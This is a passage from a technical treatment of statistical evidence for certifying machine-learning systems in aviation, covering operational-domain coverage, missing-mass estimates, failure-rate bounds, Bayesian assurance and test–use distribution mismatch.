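The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, a simplified collision avoidance system that gives vertical advice. It has five variables: the difference in altitude (100 bins), the vertical rates of the two aircraft (32 bins each), the time to closest approach (60 bins) and the previous advisory (9 values). These give 55,296,000 combinations. With so few variables, the researchers skipped the grouping step. They then reduced the intruder's vertical rate and the previous advisory to a single bin each, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 combinations.

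Two constraints reduced this number further. The first removes altitude differences too large to close in the time remaining. The intruder flies level, the other aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute (53.3 feet per second), and a near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically. The largest relevant difference with τ seconds to go is therefore

h_max = 100 + 53.3 τ feet, up to the ODD's limit of 1,500 feet.

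With 10 seconds left, for example, the researchers dropped altitudes beyond 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole altitude range is relevant. The second constraint removes diverging encounters, in which the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing. By symmetry, this halves the 192,000 combinations to 96,000. The altitude limit then reduces them to 76,416, a total reduction of about 60%.

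The 1.97 million rows of existing simulation data filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%. The average filled combination holds about 300 rows, many of them successive states from the same encounter. The constraints reduced the number of combinations to 76,416, of which the data filled 2,001, or 2.62%.

Coverage fell because the constraints removed a better-covered part of the space. Of the 115,584 combinations they discarded, 4,454 (3.85%) were filled. This part was probably better covered because the simulated aircraft manoeuvred about 30 seconds before closest approach, so the data contain many states in which it was already moving away from the intruder. Despite the drop, the constraints reduced the number of empty combinations to fill from 185,545 to 74,415.

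### Safety-relevant combinations that the method removed

The researchers say that their reduction discards no safety-relevant combination. This holds only under narrow assumptions, and there are exceptions even then.

The altitude limit assumes a level intruder, although the ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute. If each aircraft moves towards the other's altitude at that rate, their vertical separation shrinks by 1,067 feet in 10 seconds, so a difference of 1,000 feet can end in a near mid-air collision. The study discards this state, but it also specifies that the limit should use the sum of both rates when the intruder can manoeuvre, so an applicant who follows its method carefully would keep the state.

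Some diverging encounters are already dangerous. If the aircraft are 50 feet apart and separating at 100 feet per minute with 10 seconds to go, they will pass with about 67 feet between them, within the study's 100-foot threshold. Other diverging states become dangerous if the system gives bad advice. An aircraft that is below the intruder and descending is safe until the network issues a climb advisory. Testers can find such an error only by testing diverging states.

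The bins cause a smaller problem. Keeping a combination only if the midpoints of its bins satisfy both constraints leaves exactly 76,416 combinations, which suggests that the researchers applied the altitude limit at midpoints. Some combinations with midpoints just outside the limit contain states inside it. One covers altitude differences of 1,200 to 1,230 feet and times of 20 to 21 seconds. From 1,205 feet, an aircraft closing at full rate for 20.9 seconds would pass about 90 feet from the intruder. If the researchers did use the midpoint rule, they discarded 1,088 such combinations.

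The largest reduction, from 55 million to 192,000, came before the 60% that the researchers report. They argue that the previous advisory only keeps advice consistent and does not describe the encounter's geometry, but the system's output depends on that advisory. In the related ACAS Xu system, the previous advisory determines which network gives the advice. A test after "climb" may therefore give a different result from a test of the same geometry with no previous advisory.

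The constraints also bring little benefit in this case. The researchers already had ten times as many simulated rows as the 192,000 unconstrained combinations, so they could have filled every combination by spreading the simulations evenly. For a larger ODD the constraints may be essential, and the applicant should then remove a combination only if every state in its bins is harmless under every behaviour that the ODD allows.

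### Hulls, spheres and densities

Geometric measures treat each record as a point in the space of parameters. They need no bins, but each involves arbitrary choices or fails to capture some aspects of coverage. Stefani and colleagues summarise work by Hirschle, who examined two existing measures and proposed two new ones.

The first existing measure is the share of the ODD that lies inside the convex hull of the records. Adding a record inside the hull does not change this share, even if the record fills a large gap. If every runway image had either very high or very low values of distance and visibility, the hull could cover almost the whole range of both with no images from the middle. Computing the hull also becomes impractical with many parameters.

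A second measure places a sphere around each record and compares the total volume of the spheres with the volume of the ODD. The result depends on the radius and can exceed 100% because overlaps are counted more than once. For 100 records in a square with sides of length 1, circles of radius 0.1 have a total area of 3.14, or 314% of the square, even if all the records lie in one corner. With ten parameters, the result can instead be very low, because even a sphere that touches every side of a ten-dimensional cube fills only 0.25% of it, compared with 79% for a circle in a square.

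One of Hirschle's new measures uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each record and adds them up. The sum is high where records are dense and low where they are scarce. Of the approaches Hirschle studied, this one showed promise for larger numbers of parameters, and it can locate thinly covered regions. The applicant still has to choose the width of the bumps and the density that counts as covered. In data from ordinary operation, a low density may only mean that a condition is rare.

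Similar measures work on images without recorded parameters. *Coverage*, a page in the documentation of the software tool DataEval, gives the example of a data set with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the tool looks for images with too few close neighbours. The default requirement is 20 neighbours, and the documentation cites advice to use 20 to 50. With the adaptive setting, the tool always flags a fixed share of the images, 1% by default, so a flag only means that an image is among the most isolated. The tool also can't detect that cows on beaches are missing entirely, because it only flags images that are in the data set.

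### Estimating the probability of unseen combinations

An empty bin matters less if its conditions almost never occur. The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of all combinations missing from a random sample and requires no model of the distribution. I. J. Good published it in 1953, after working on the problem with Alan Turing.

To see how it works, remove one record from the data and check whether its combination still occurs among the others. If not, the record would have been a surprise. This happens exactly for the combinations that occur once, called singletons. The share of surprises among the existing records therefore estimates the probability that the next record will bring a new combination:

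estimated unseen probability = singletons / number of independent records

If 10,000 scenes contain 120 singletons, the estimate is 120/10,000 = 1.2%. In the ten-parameter example, 10,000 scenes can fill at most about 0.1% of the 9,765,625 combinations, yet the combinations they contain would account for about 98.8% of operation.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The records are independent. If 100 images come from each flight, a combination met on only one flight may appear 100 times and no longer count as a singleton. The applicant can remove whole flights instead of images. If 60 of 1,000 flights include a combination that no other flight has, about 6% of future flights will bring something new.
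- The records are a random sample of operation. An applicant who adds a second record for each singleton would lower the estimate to zero without changing what the aircraft meets.
- Operation stays the same. The estimate covers rare conditions in the current distribution and not, for instance, those at a new customer's airports.
- The bins were fixed beforehand. Wider bins produce fewer singletons, and a parameter that nobody recorded produces none.

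The estimate also needs a confidence bound. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, prove one that holds for every distribution. With n records and a permitted error probability δ, the unseen probability is at most

singletons/n + (1 + √2) √(ln(4/δ)/n)

For 120 singletons, 10,000 scenes and 95% confidence, the bound is 1.2% + 5.1%, or about 6.3%. The 5.1% margin does not depend on the number of singletons, so the bound would be 5.1% even with none. Reducing the margin to one percentage point takes about 255,000 independent scenes.

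This bound is cautious. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's mean squared error, for the least favourable distribution, is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. With 10,000 records, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.8 percentage points. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often large errors can occur, then gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.7%, which is tighter than 6.3% but still nearly four times the estimate.

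Very small probabilities are harder to estimate. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can reliably estimate the unseen probability to within a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution. An applicant therefore can't use a few thousand records to show that the unseen combinations have a total probability of one in a million.

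As *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes, bounds of this kind apply to all unseen combinations together, not to any particular one. If the safety assessment specifies a combination in advance and none of 10,000 independent scenes contains it, its probability is below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. The calculation would be too optimistic for a combination picked afterwards from the list of empty bins.

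Two extensions are useful for certification. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) measures how much of operation falls in conditions with fewer than a required number of records. The same method of removing one record gives a simple estimate. For a minimum of 30, the applicant counts the records whose combination occurs 30 times or fewer. If there are 1,500 of them among 10,000, about 15% of future scenes will come from combinations with fewer than 30 records. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces the bins with spheres around the records. The share of records with no neighbour within a chosen distance then estimates how often a new record will lie further than that from everything in the data, which the volume of the spheres does not show. The applicant still has to choose the distance.

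### The dispute over improbable combinations

The DLR researchers require a record for every combination that the constraints allow, however improbable. They acknowledge that this can direct effort to conditions that rarely occur, and they allow improbable combinations to be filtered out if the authority accepts it. They base the rule on EASA's request for completeness, which they take to mean that no safety gaps may remain in the ODD.

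Wiesbrock objects that techniques such as combinatorial testing ignore the statistical nature of learned models. He argues that a single wrong output does not make a model defective, so only the proportion of wrong outputs matters, and that this proportion is meaningless unless we know how often the conditions occur in use. He also wants complete test sets, but considers completeness insufficient.

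Wiesbrock is right about failure rates. Suppose the runway system, with its original four parameters, is tested once in each of the 625 combinations, and one combination makes up 20% of all approaches. A model that fails on 95% of the images in that combination, and nowhere else, would pass all 625 tests one time in 20. Its failure rate in use would be 19%. A random sample of 625 approaches would include about 125 from that combination, and the model would almost certainly fail many times.

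Deliberate tests are most useful where a rare condition makes the model fail almost every time. Suppose the model always fails in a condition that occurs on one approach in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 approaches has less than a 10% chance of including that condition, while one deliberate test would reveal the failure. A failure rate of one in 100,000 may be far too high if the failure could be hazardous.

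A test set that fills combinations is good for finding systematic failures, checking that the retrained model still handles known difficult cases, and showing that no required condition went untested. A random sample can be used to estimate a failure rate and compute the Good-Turing estimate. Photographing all 9,765,625 combinations in the larger runway ODD is not feasible, so a workable minimum would be to cover the value pairs that EASA's LM-16 suggests and the higher-order combinations that the safety assessment names, and to add a separate random sample.

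If an applicant wants a single set for both purposes, it is better to fill the gaps first and then either add records to correct the proportions or weight the results, because adding records for rare combinations changes the distribution. Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first because, they say, adding data to correct a distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. But added records cannot empty a bin that is already full, so the earlier check would still hold.

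### What one passing record in a bin is worth

If one image drawn at random from a bin passes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate in that bin is still 95%, because a model that fails on 95% of the images passes a single test one time in 20. Ten passes with no failures lower the limit to 26%, and 30 lower it to 9.5%. A limit of 1% takes about 300, as with the label checks. These limits do not apply if the engineers choose the images themselves, for instance by picking the clearest ones.

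In the runway system, all images in a bin share a range of distance, visibility, sun angle and lateral angle. They may still show different airports, wet or dry tarmac, and roads that look like runways. Narrower bins do not remove this variation, because the parameters do not describe it. The DLR researchers accept that coverage is necessary for safety but not sufficient. They compare this to conventional software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if it disturbs the program's state and the disturbance reaches the output.

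A VerticalCAS bin spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second. The correct advice may change within the bin, and one record tests only one side of that change. Because the VerticalCAS network is small, the applicant can use a verifier to check every state in the bin. That is not possible for a bin of runway images, so the applicant needs many independent images from it.

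## From representative test data to a bound on the failure rate

Once the labels are sound and the test set follows the target distribution, the applicant runs the model and counts its failures. The count gives an upper bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence level. A few thousand independent tests can support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Aviation requires a rate a million times lower for catastrophic failures, and testing alone cannot support that claim with any practical number of tests.

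### Counting failures

The calculation for error-free label checks also works for failure-free tests. If a model fails on a share p of inputs and the tests are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For p = 10⁻³, n is about 3,000. A model that fails more often than once in a thousand inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so a clean result supports a failure rate below 10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

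If the model fails k times, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. The table shows how many tests support a limit of 10⁻³.

| Failures | Tests needed | Failure rate in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 0.021% |
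| 2 | 6,300 | 0.032% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 0.048% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 0.059% |
| 50 | 63,300 | 0.079% |

A short test needs few cases, but a good model may well fail it. If the true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the model has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. If the test has 17,000 cases and allows up to 10 failures, the model's chance of passing is about 77%. The applicant can use the validation data to estimate the failure rate and then choose a test size that gives the model a reasonable chance of passing.

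As in a label audit, the applicant has to choose the sample size before testing. Suppose the applicant plans 3,000 tests but extends the series to 4,740 after one failure and to 6,300 after two. Each size would be correct if chosen in advance, but extending the series gives a model with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻³ three chances to pass, so it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

The tests must also be independent. Images from the same flight may not be, so the cautious approach is to count each flight as one observation. If a model has no failures on 100,000 runway images from 1,000 flights, this approach supports an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate per flight, rather than 0.003% per image.

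### The test procedure in TÜV Austria's audit catalogue

The certification company TÜV Austria includes such a test in its audit catalogue for AI systems, which Schweighofer and colleagues described in 2025. The developers first define the application domain by specifying how the data arise in practice, what technical conditions an input must meet, and how a third party could draw independent samples. They then set minimum performance requirements. The initial thresholds come from the business case and legal obligations, and a risk analysis refines them. Finally, a statistical test on independent samples must confirm that the system meets each requirement.

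The test starts from the assumption that the model is not good enough and checks whether the data refute it. In the catalogue's example, a classifier must be more than 90% accurate, and it gets 94% of its test cases right. The significance level is 5%.

| Test cases | Correct | Lower 95% confidence limit for accuracy | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 88.5% | 0.117 | Not confirmed |
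| 200 | 188 | 90.4% | 0.032 | Confirmed |

With 100 cases, a classifier that is exactly 90% accurate would do at least this well about 12% of the time. The failed test therefore doesn't show that the classifier is bad, only that the evidence is too weak. (The white paper writes the hypotheses with the symbol for observed accuracy, but they must refer to the true accuracy, because nobody needs a test to find out whether 94% exceeds 90%.)

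When a system has several requirements, the catalogue sets one significance level for all of them together, and the white paper suggests meeting it with the Bonferroni correction. With five requirements and an overall level of 5%, each test uses 1%, so showing that a failure rate is below p takes about 4.6/p test cases without a failure, instead of 3/p. As with the equivalence tests for several parameters, this is stricter than necessary if the model must pass every test, unless the developers also want to quote all five bounds together.

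The catalogue also differs from EASA on representativeness. The auditors accept a test set as representative if it was drawn independently and at random according to the written definition of the domain. If the definition is ambiguous, they ask how an "average informed user" would understand it, a standard borrowed from product liability law. However, drawing such a sample requires access to the whole domain, which the developer of a new landing aid doesn't have because some of the flights in it have not yet taken place.

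### Weighting the results by condition

If a sampling plan deliberately uses different proportions of cases than occur in operation, the applicant has to weight the results by the target distribution, and the confidence bound then depends on the weights.

Suppose combination h makes up a share w_h of use and has n_h test images, and the model passes all of them. If its failure rate in each combination is p_h, the probability of this result is about e^(−Σ n_h p_h). This stays above 5% as long as Σ n_h p_h is below 3. The overall failure rate is Σ w_h p_h, and it is highest when all the failures fall in the combination with the most weight per image. The upper bound is therefore

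3 × the largest value of w_h/n_h

For the runway system's four combinations of visibility and sun elevation, 1,000 failure-free images in the proportions of use give a bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Using 250 images of each combination raises the bound to 3 × 0.75/250 = 0.9%, because only 250 images then cover good visibility with a high sun, which accounts for 75% of approaches. The earlier plan with moderate oversampling (650, 240, 75 and 35 images) gives 0.35%, only slightly above the proportional bound, and provides better information about rare conditions.

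If there are failures, the simplest safe method is to calculate a separate bound for each combination at 98.75% confidence, multiply each bound by its combination's weight and add the results. The four bounds then all hold at once with at least 95% confidence. With 2, 5, 12 and 50 failures in the four groups of 250, the weighted estimate is 1.4% and the bound is about 4%. A normal approximation gives 2.2%, but it is unreliable here because the group with the most weight had only two failures.

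### Using one test set several times

The 5% risk applies to one model and one test. Suppose developers test 20 models on the same data and keep one that passes. If all 20 have a failure rate of p, the probability that at least one passes without a failure is at most 20 × (1 − p)ⁿ. For M models, keeping this risk at 5% takes

n = ln(M/0.05)/p

For 20 models and a limit of 10⁻³, that is about 6,000 tests, twice as many as for one model.

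Even with a new test set for each model, an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing its 3,000 tests, so the chance that at least one of 20 such models passes is 64%. An assessor should therefore ask how many models the applicant tested, including those that failed.

The formula assumes that developers learn only whether a model passed. If they see a score and adapt the next model to it, M has to count every model they might have built. With ten possible scores, there is one possible first model, up to 10 second models and up to 100 third models. Three rounds therefore involve up to 111 possible models, which requires about 7,700 tests. If the developers see the images that caused failures, they could train the model on those images, and the test set would no longer provide a useful bound.

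### Generalisation bounds

Training also selects a model by its results on data, but from a far larger number of possible models. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the selected model can be on new data from the same distribution than on its training data. In their 2020 report, EASA and Daedalean classified the known bounds in a grid. In 2024, the MLEAP Consortium added newer methods to this grid while reviewing ways to guarantee performance on unseen data. A generalisation bound would be attractive because it uses the training data, which the applicant already has, and requires no separate test set.

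The size of the bound follows from the same reasoning as for repeated tests. Suppose that, before training, the developers fix a code that describes any possible network in bits, and that the trained network needs C bits and makes no errors on n independent training images. There are at most 2^C networks with a description of that length, so C ln 2 takes the place of ln M. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then at most

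(C ln 2 + 3)/n

A small network with a million 8-bit weights takes 8 million bits to describe. With a million training images, the formula gives an upper bound of about 550% on the failure rate. Researchers call a bound above 100% "vacuous", because it rules out no possible failure rate. To support a failure rate of 10⁻³ with the same images, the developers would have to compress the network to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. A separate test set would need only 3,000 images, whatever the size of the network.

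More refined versions, called PAC-Bayes bounds, replace the description length with a measure of how far training moved a probability distribution over the weights from one chosen beforehand. This measure can be much smaller than the number of stored bits, but with no training errors and a failure-rate limit of 10⁻³, it must still stay below the equivalent of roughly 1,400 bits. The same requirement applies to bounds of this type from 2025 and 2026. Much of the research aims for any bound below 100%, which helps to explain why networks generalise but is far from what certification needs. A recent bound is tight enough only if it gives the required figure for the applicant's own network.

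Other bounds depend on norms, which measure the size of the weights. The MLEAP Consortium lists misunderstanding generalisation bounds among the common pitfalls in developing models, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used such a measure to compare two networks could choose the worse one. Every bound described here assumes that the data come from the distribution expected in use, so representativeness remains just as important.

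### Why testing cannot support one failure in a billion hours

Safety requirements for aircraft are usually stated per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of no failures in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/λ. For aircraft that fly around the clock, the requirements translate as follows.

| Limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one aircraft | With 100 aircraft |
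|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,420 years |

The last row is the requirement of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures in civil transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why such a strict requirement is reasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Their figures imply about 100 million flight hours over the fleet's life, which is only a thirtieth of the failure-free hours in the table.

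Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year. They considered a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. If the system handles 10 inputs per second, it receives 360,000 inputs per mission, so its probability of failure on each input must be at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. One copy of a system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

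They also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from earlier failures. Reliability growth models estimate how the failure rate falls as programmers find and remove faults. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as the number of removed faults rose from one to six. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate. Finding the last one would take about 10¹⁴ test cases, or 340,000 years at a tenth of a second each. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

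Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives few inputs in service. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. But a flight control system handles at least 10 inputs per second, and the runway system's camera takes 30 images per second. Redundancy does not solve the problem either. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would meet the limit together if they failed independently, but experiments have shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others, and the same seems just as likely to be true for two networks that both have to find a runway in haze.

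Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a failure-free test implies about the future. If an observer initially considers every value of λ equally plausible, then after t₀ hours without a failure the density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over this density gives

∫ e^(−λt) t₀ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The result is one half when t = t₀. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer with no other evidence must see a billion hours without failure before the system has even odds of surviving a billion more.

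Littlewood and Strigini found that other evidence helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, this probability is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the earlier products were similar and are known to have met the target. For software, Littlewood and Strigini see no convincing way to measure similarity.

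Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and the only way Littlewood and Strigini see to rule this out is another long period without failures. Retraining a network can change all its weights at once, so an applicant who retrains the runway model after a failed test has even less reason to carry over the old results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software.

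Standards have not resolved the conflict. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) considered their message still valid but objected that other authors commonly credited them with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They had claimed no such limit, because what testing can support depends on the system and the budget. They also noted that faster computers make very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubt is now about whether the test equipment and the software that checks the outputs are reliable.

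For the runway system, validating the image generator may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. If each flight hour contains one approach and the applicant tests 100 images from each approach, 3 billion hours correspond to 300 billion images. Computers that process 10,000 images per second would finish in about a year. The applicant would then have to show that the generator leaves out no condition in which the model fails, even one that occurs on only a few approaches in a billion, and no collection of real photographs is large enough to show that.

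### Adding evidence from before the test

The classical bound does not give the probability that the model is good. Suppose nine out of ten models submitted for testing have a failure rate of 10⁻³, and the rest never fail. All the perfect models and 5% of the others pass 3,000 tests, so only 69% of the models that pass are perfect, although each passed at "95% confidence". To calculate that probability, the assessor needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test.

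Few assessors can justify a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴. Many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test.

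Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit that the applicant wants to demonstrate, with p larger than ε. After n tests without a failure, the worst prior has only two possible values. If the model is good, its failure rate is exactly ε, the value at which a clean result is least likely. If it is bad, its failure rate is just above p, where it has the best chance of passing anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence that the failure rate is at most p:

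θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table shows how many failure-free tests raise this to 95%. In both columns, ε is a tenth of the limit.

| Prior confidence θ | Tests for a limit of 10⁻³ | Hours for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 5.7 billion |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1,730 | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 | 830 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

At moderate limits, the method considerably reduces the testing required. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that it could make the amount of testing feasible when prior confidence is already fairly high. But for a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, an applicant with 90% prior confidence would still need 830 million hours of testing. An applicant who can run only 10,000 hours would need a prior confidence of 94.99996% to reach 95%, so nearly all the assurance would have to come from the prior. Zhao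 and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice. Their method addresses the complaint that Bayesian results depend on arbitrary priors, but it does not overturn the 1993 conclusion.

Prior confidence therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. For a network alone, the track record of earlier models is an obvious source of evidence. By the formula for past successes, a prior confidence of 90% requires eight earlier models built in the same way, all with failure rates below 10⁻⁴. Showing this at 95% confidence requires about 30,000 failure-free tests for each model, so the approach suits companies with long service records better than newcomers.

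A single failure greatly increases the number of tests this method requires. To account for failures, the assessor also has to state a lower limit on the failure rate, since no system is perfect. Suppose the model fails once, the prior confidence is 90%, and the lower limit is 10⁻¹⁵. Under the worst prior, a good model has a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁵, so even one failure suggests a bad model. The number of tests needed to support a bound of 10⁻³ rises from 830 to about 28,400, while the classical number rises only from 3,000 to 4,740. With a lower limit of 10⁻⁶, the method would need about 7,700 tests. The result depends heavily on the lower limit, which few assessors can determine precisely, so they should report the result for several lower limits.

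Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that how detailed the failure records are also matters. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger. Without failures, recording the two types separately makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor who knows only the total can regain the lost confidence through further failure-free operation.

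If the assessor knows the type of failure observed but has set a lower limit only for the total failure rate, confidence drops to zero and never recovers, because under the worst prior a good monitor could never fail in that way. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a separate lower limit for each of the two types. Coarse records can therefore make a claim look better supported than it is, even when the assessor uses them cautiously. For the runway system, the applicant should record separately whether the model missed the runway or reported it in the wrong place.

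These calculations also assume independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to cases where a failure may make the next one more or less likely.

Evidence from one set of conditions may also count in another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. Adverse scenarios make up 14% of driving in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that the summer failure rate is no higher. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴. For a failure-rate limit of 10⁻³, the researchers find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

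The modest exchange rate is plausible, but the published confidence levels look too high. For 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, the paper reports 84.4%, whereas the two-point formula above gives 82.7%. With 1,000 winter scenarios added, the paper reports 89.9%, but at least one prior that satisfies all the stated conditions gives only 84.7%. A conservative bound should not exceed the result for any permitted prior. The paper omits the proof of its theorem, so an assessor should recalculate the figures before relying on them.

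### What a mismatch with use can hide

All these bounds apply to the distribution from which the test inputs came. Suppose bin i makes up a share pᵢ of use and qᵢ of the test data, and the model's failure rate within the bin is fᵢ in both. The difference between the two overall failure rates is

F(use) − F(test) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) fᵢ

Since each fᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the two failure rates differ most when the model always fails in the bins more common in use than in the test and never fails in the others. They can therefore differ by at most the sum of the positive differences pᵢ − qᵢ, which is the total variation distance. If the applicant can also show that every fᵢ lies between a and b, the maximum difference shrinks to (b − a) times that distance. The runway model's failure rates in the four combinations ranged from 1% to 20%, so a distance of 0.01 could change its overall rate by at most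 0.19 percentage points.

Without such limits on the failure rates within bins, even a small mismatch can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a model always fails under certain conditions and never elsewhere. If those conditions make up 1.01% of use but only 0.01% of the test data, the failure rate in use is 101 times the rate in testing.

| | Share of use | Share of test data | Model's failure rate |
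|---|---|---|---|
| Rare conditions | 1.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
| All other conditions | 98.99% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Overall failure rate | 1.01% | 0.01% | |

The total variation distance is 0.01, exactly the difference between the two failure rates. Cramér's V is

√(0.01²/0.0101 + 0.01²/0.9899) ≈ 0.10

This is the edge of the band that the DLR researchers rate as "excellent". The Kullback-Leibler divergence is about 0.037, which they also rate as "excellent", and neither bin is empty. Yet the model fails 101 times as often in use as in the test. With 3,000 independent test images, there is a 74% chance that none shows the rare conditions. The applicant would then report a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, when the true rate in use is about ten times that bound.

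A general inequality links V to the failure rates. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

(F(use) − F(test))² ≤ V² × F(use) × (1 − F(use))

If the failure rate under the test distribution is zero, the failure rate in use can be as high as V²/(1 + V²), or roughly V² when V is small. A V of 0.10 therefore allows a failure rate in use of about 1%. Keeping that rate below 10⁻³ requires a V below about 0.032, and keeping it below 10⁻⁵ requires a V below about 0.0032, so no fixed scale from "excellent" to "fail" can suit all these limits.

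Any possible mismatch between the test data and the conditions of use adds to the statistical bound. If 3,000 failure-free tests support a limit of 0.1% and the total variation distance may be as large as 0.01, the applicant can claim only that the failure rate in use is below 1.1%. A million more tests from the same distribution would still leave this bound above 1%. To lower it further, the applicant has to reduce the mismatch, either by collecting more data from the under-represented conditions or by weighting the results.

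Both remedies require the applicant to know accurately what proportion of operational cases falls in each bin. The applicant can count the proportions in the test set exactly, but has to estimate those in operation from records. With five bins, the confidence bound used earlier for total variation distance requires about 3.2 million independent operational records to estimate the proportions to within 0.001, about a thousand times the 3,000 tests needed for a failure rate of the same size. However, records of distance or visibility are much cheaper than labelled images, and the applicant needs fewer of them if the model's failure rate is known to be low in every bin.

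The derivation also assumes that the failure rates within bins stay the same. If they are fᵢ in the test and gᵢ in use, the full difference is

F(use) − F(test) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) fᵢ + Σ pᵢ (gᵢ − fᵢ)

The total variation distance between the bin shares limits only the first sum. For example, 75% of approaches have good visibility and a high sun, and the runway model fails on 1% of the test images taken in these conditions. If it fails on 2% of them at a new customer's airports because the runways there have worn markings, the overall failure rate rises by 0.75 percentage points, even if every bin has the right share.

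## Comparing training and test data with operational data

A test set can match its target in distance, visibility and sun angle even though its images differ from those seen in operation, for instance because the aircraft carry a newer camera. The applicant can look for such differences by comparing whole images. Before approval, the applicant can compare simulated test images with real ones, and after approval, the test set with operational logs.

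### Maximum mean discrepancy

If two distributions are equal, any function of an image has the same average under both. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, used this fact to measure how much two data sets differ. They consider a class of smooth functions and take the one whose averages over the two data sets differ most, and they call that difference the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

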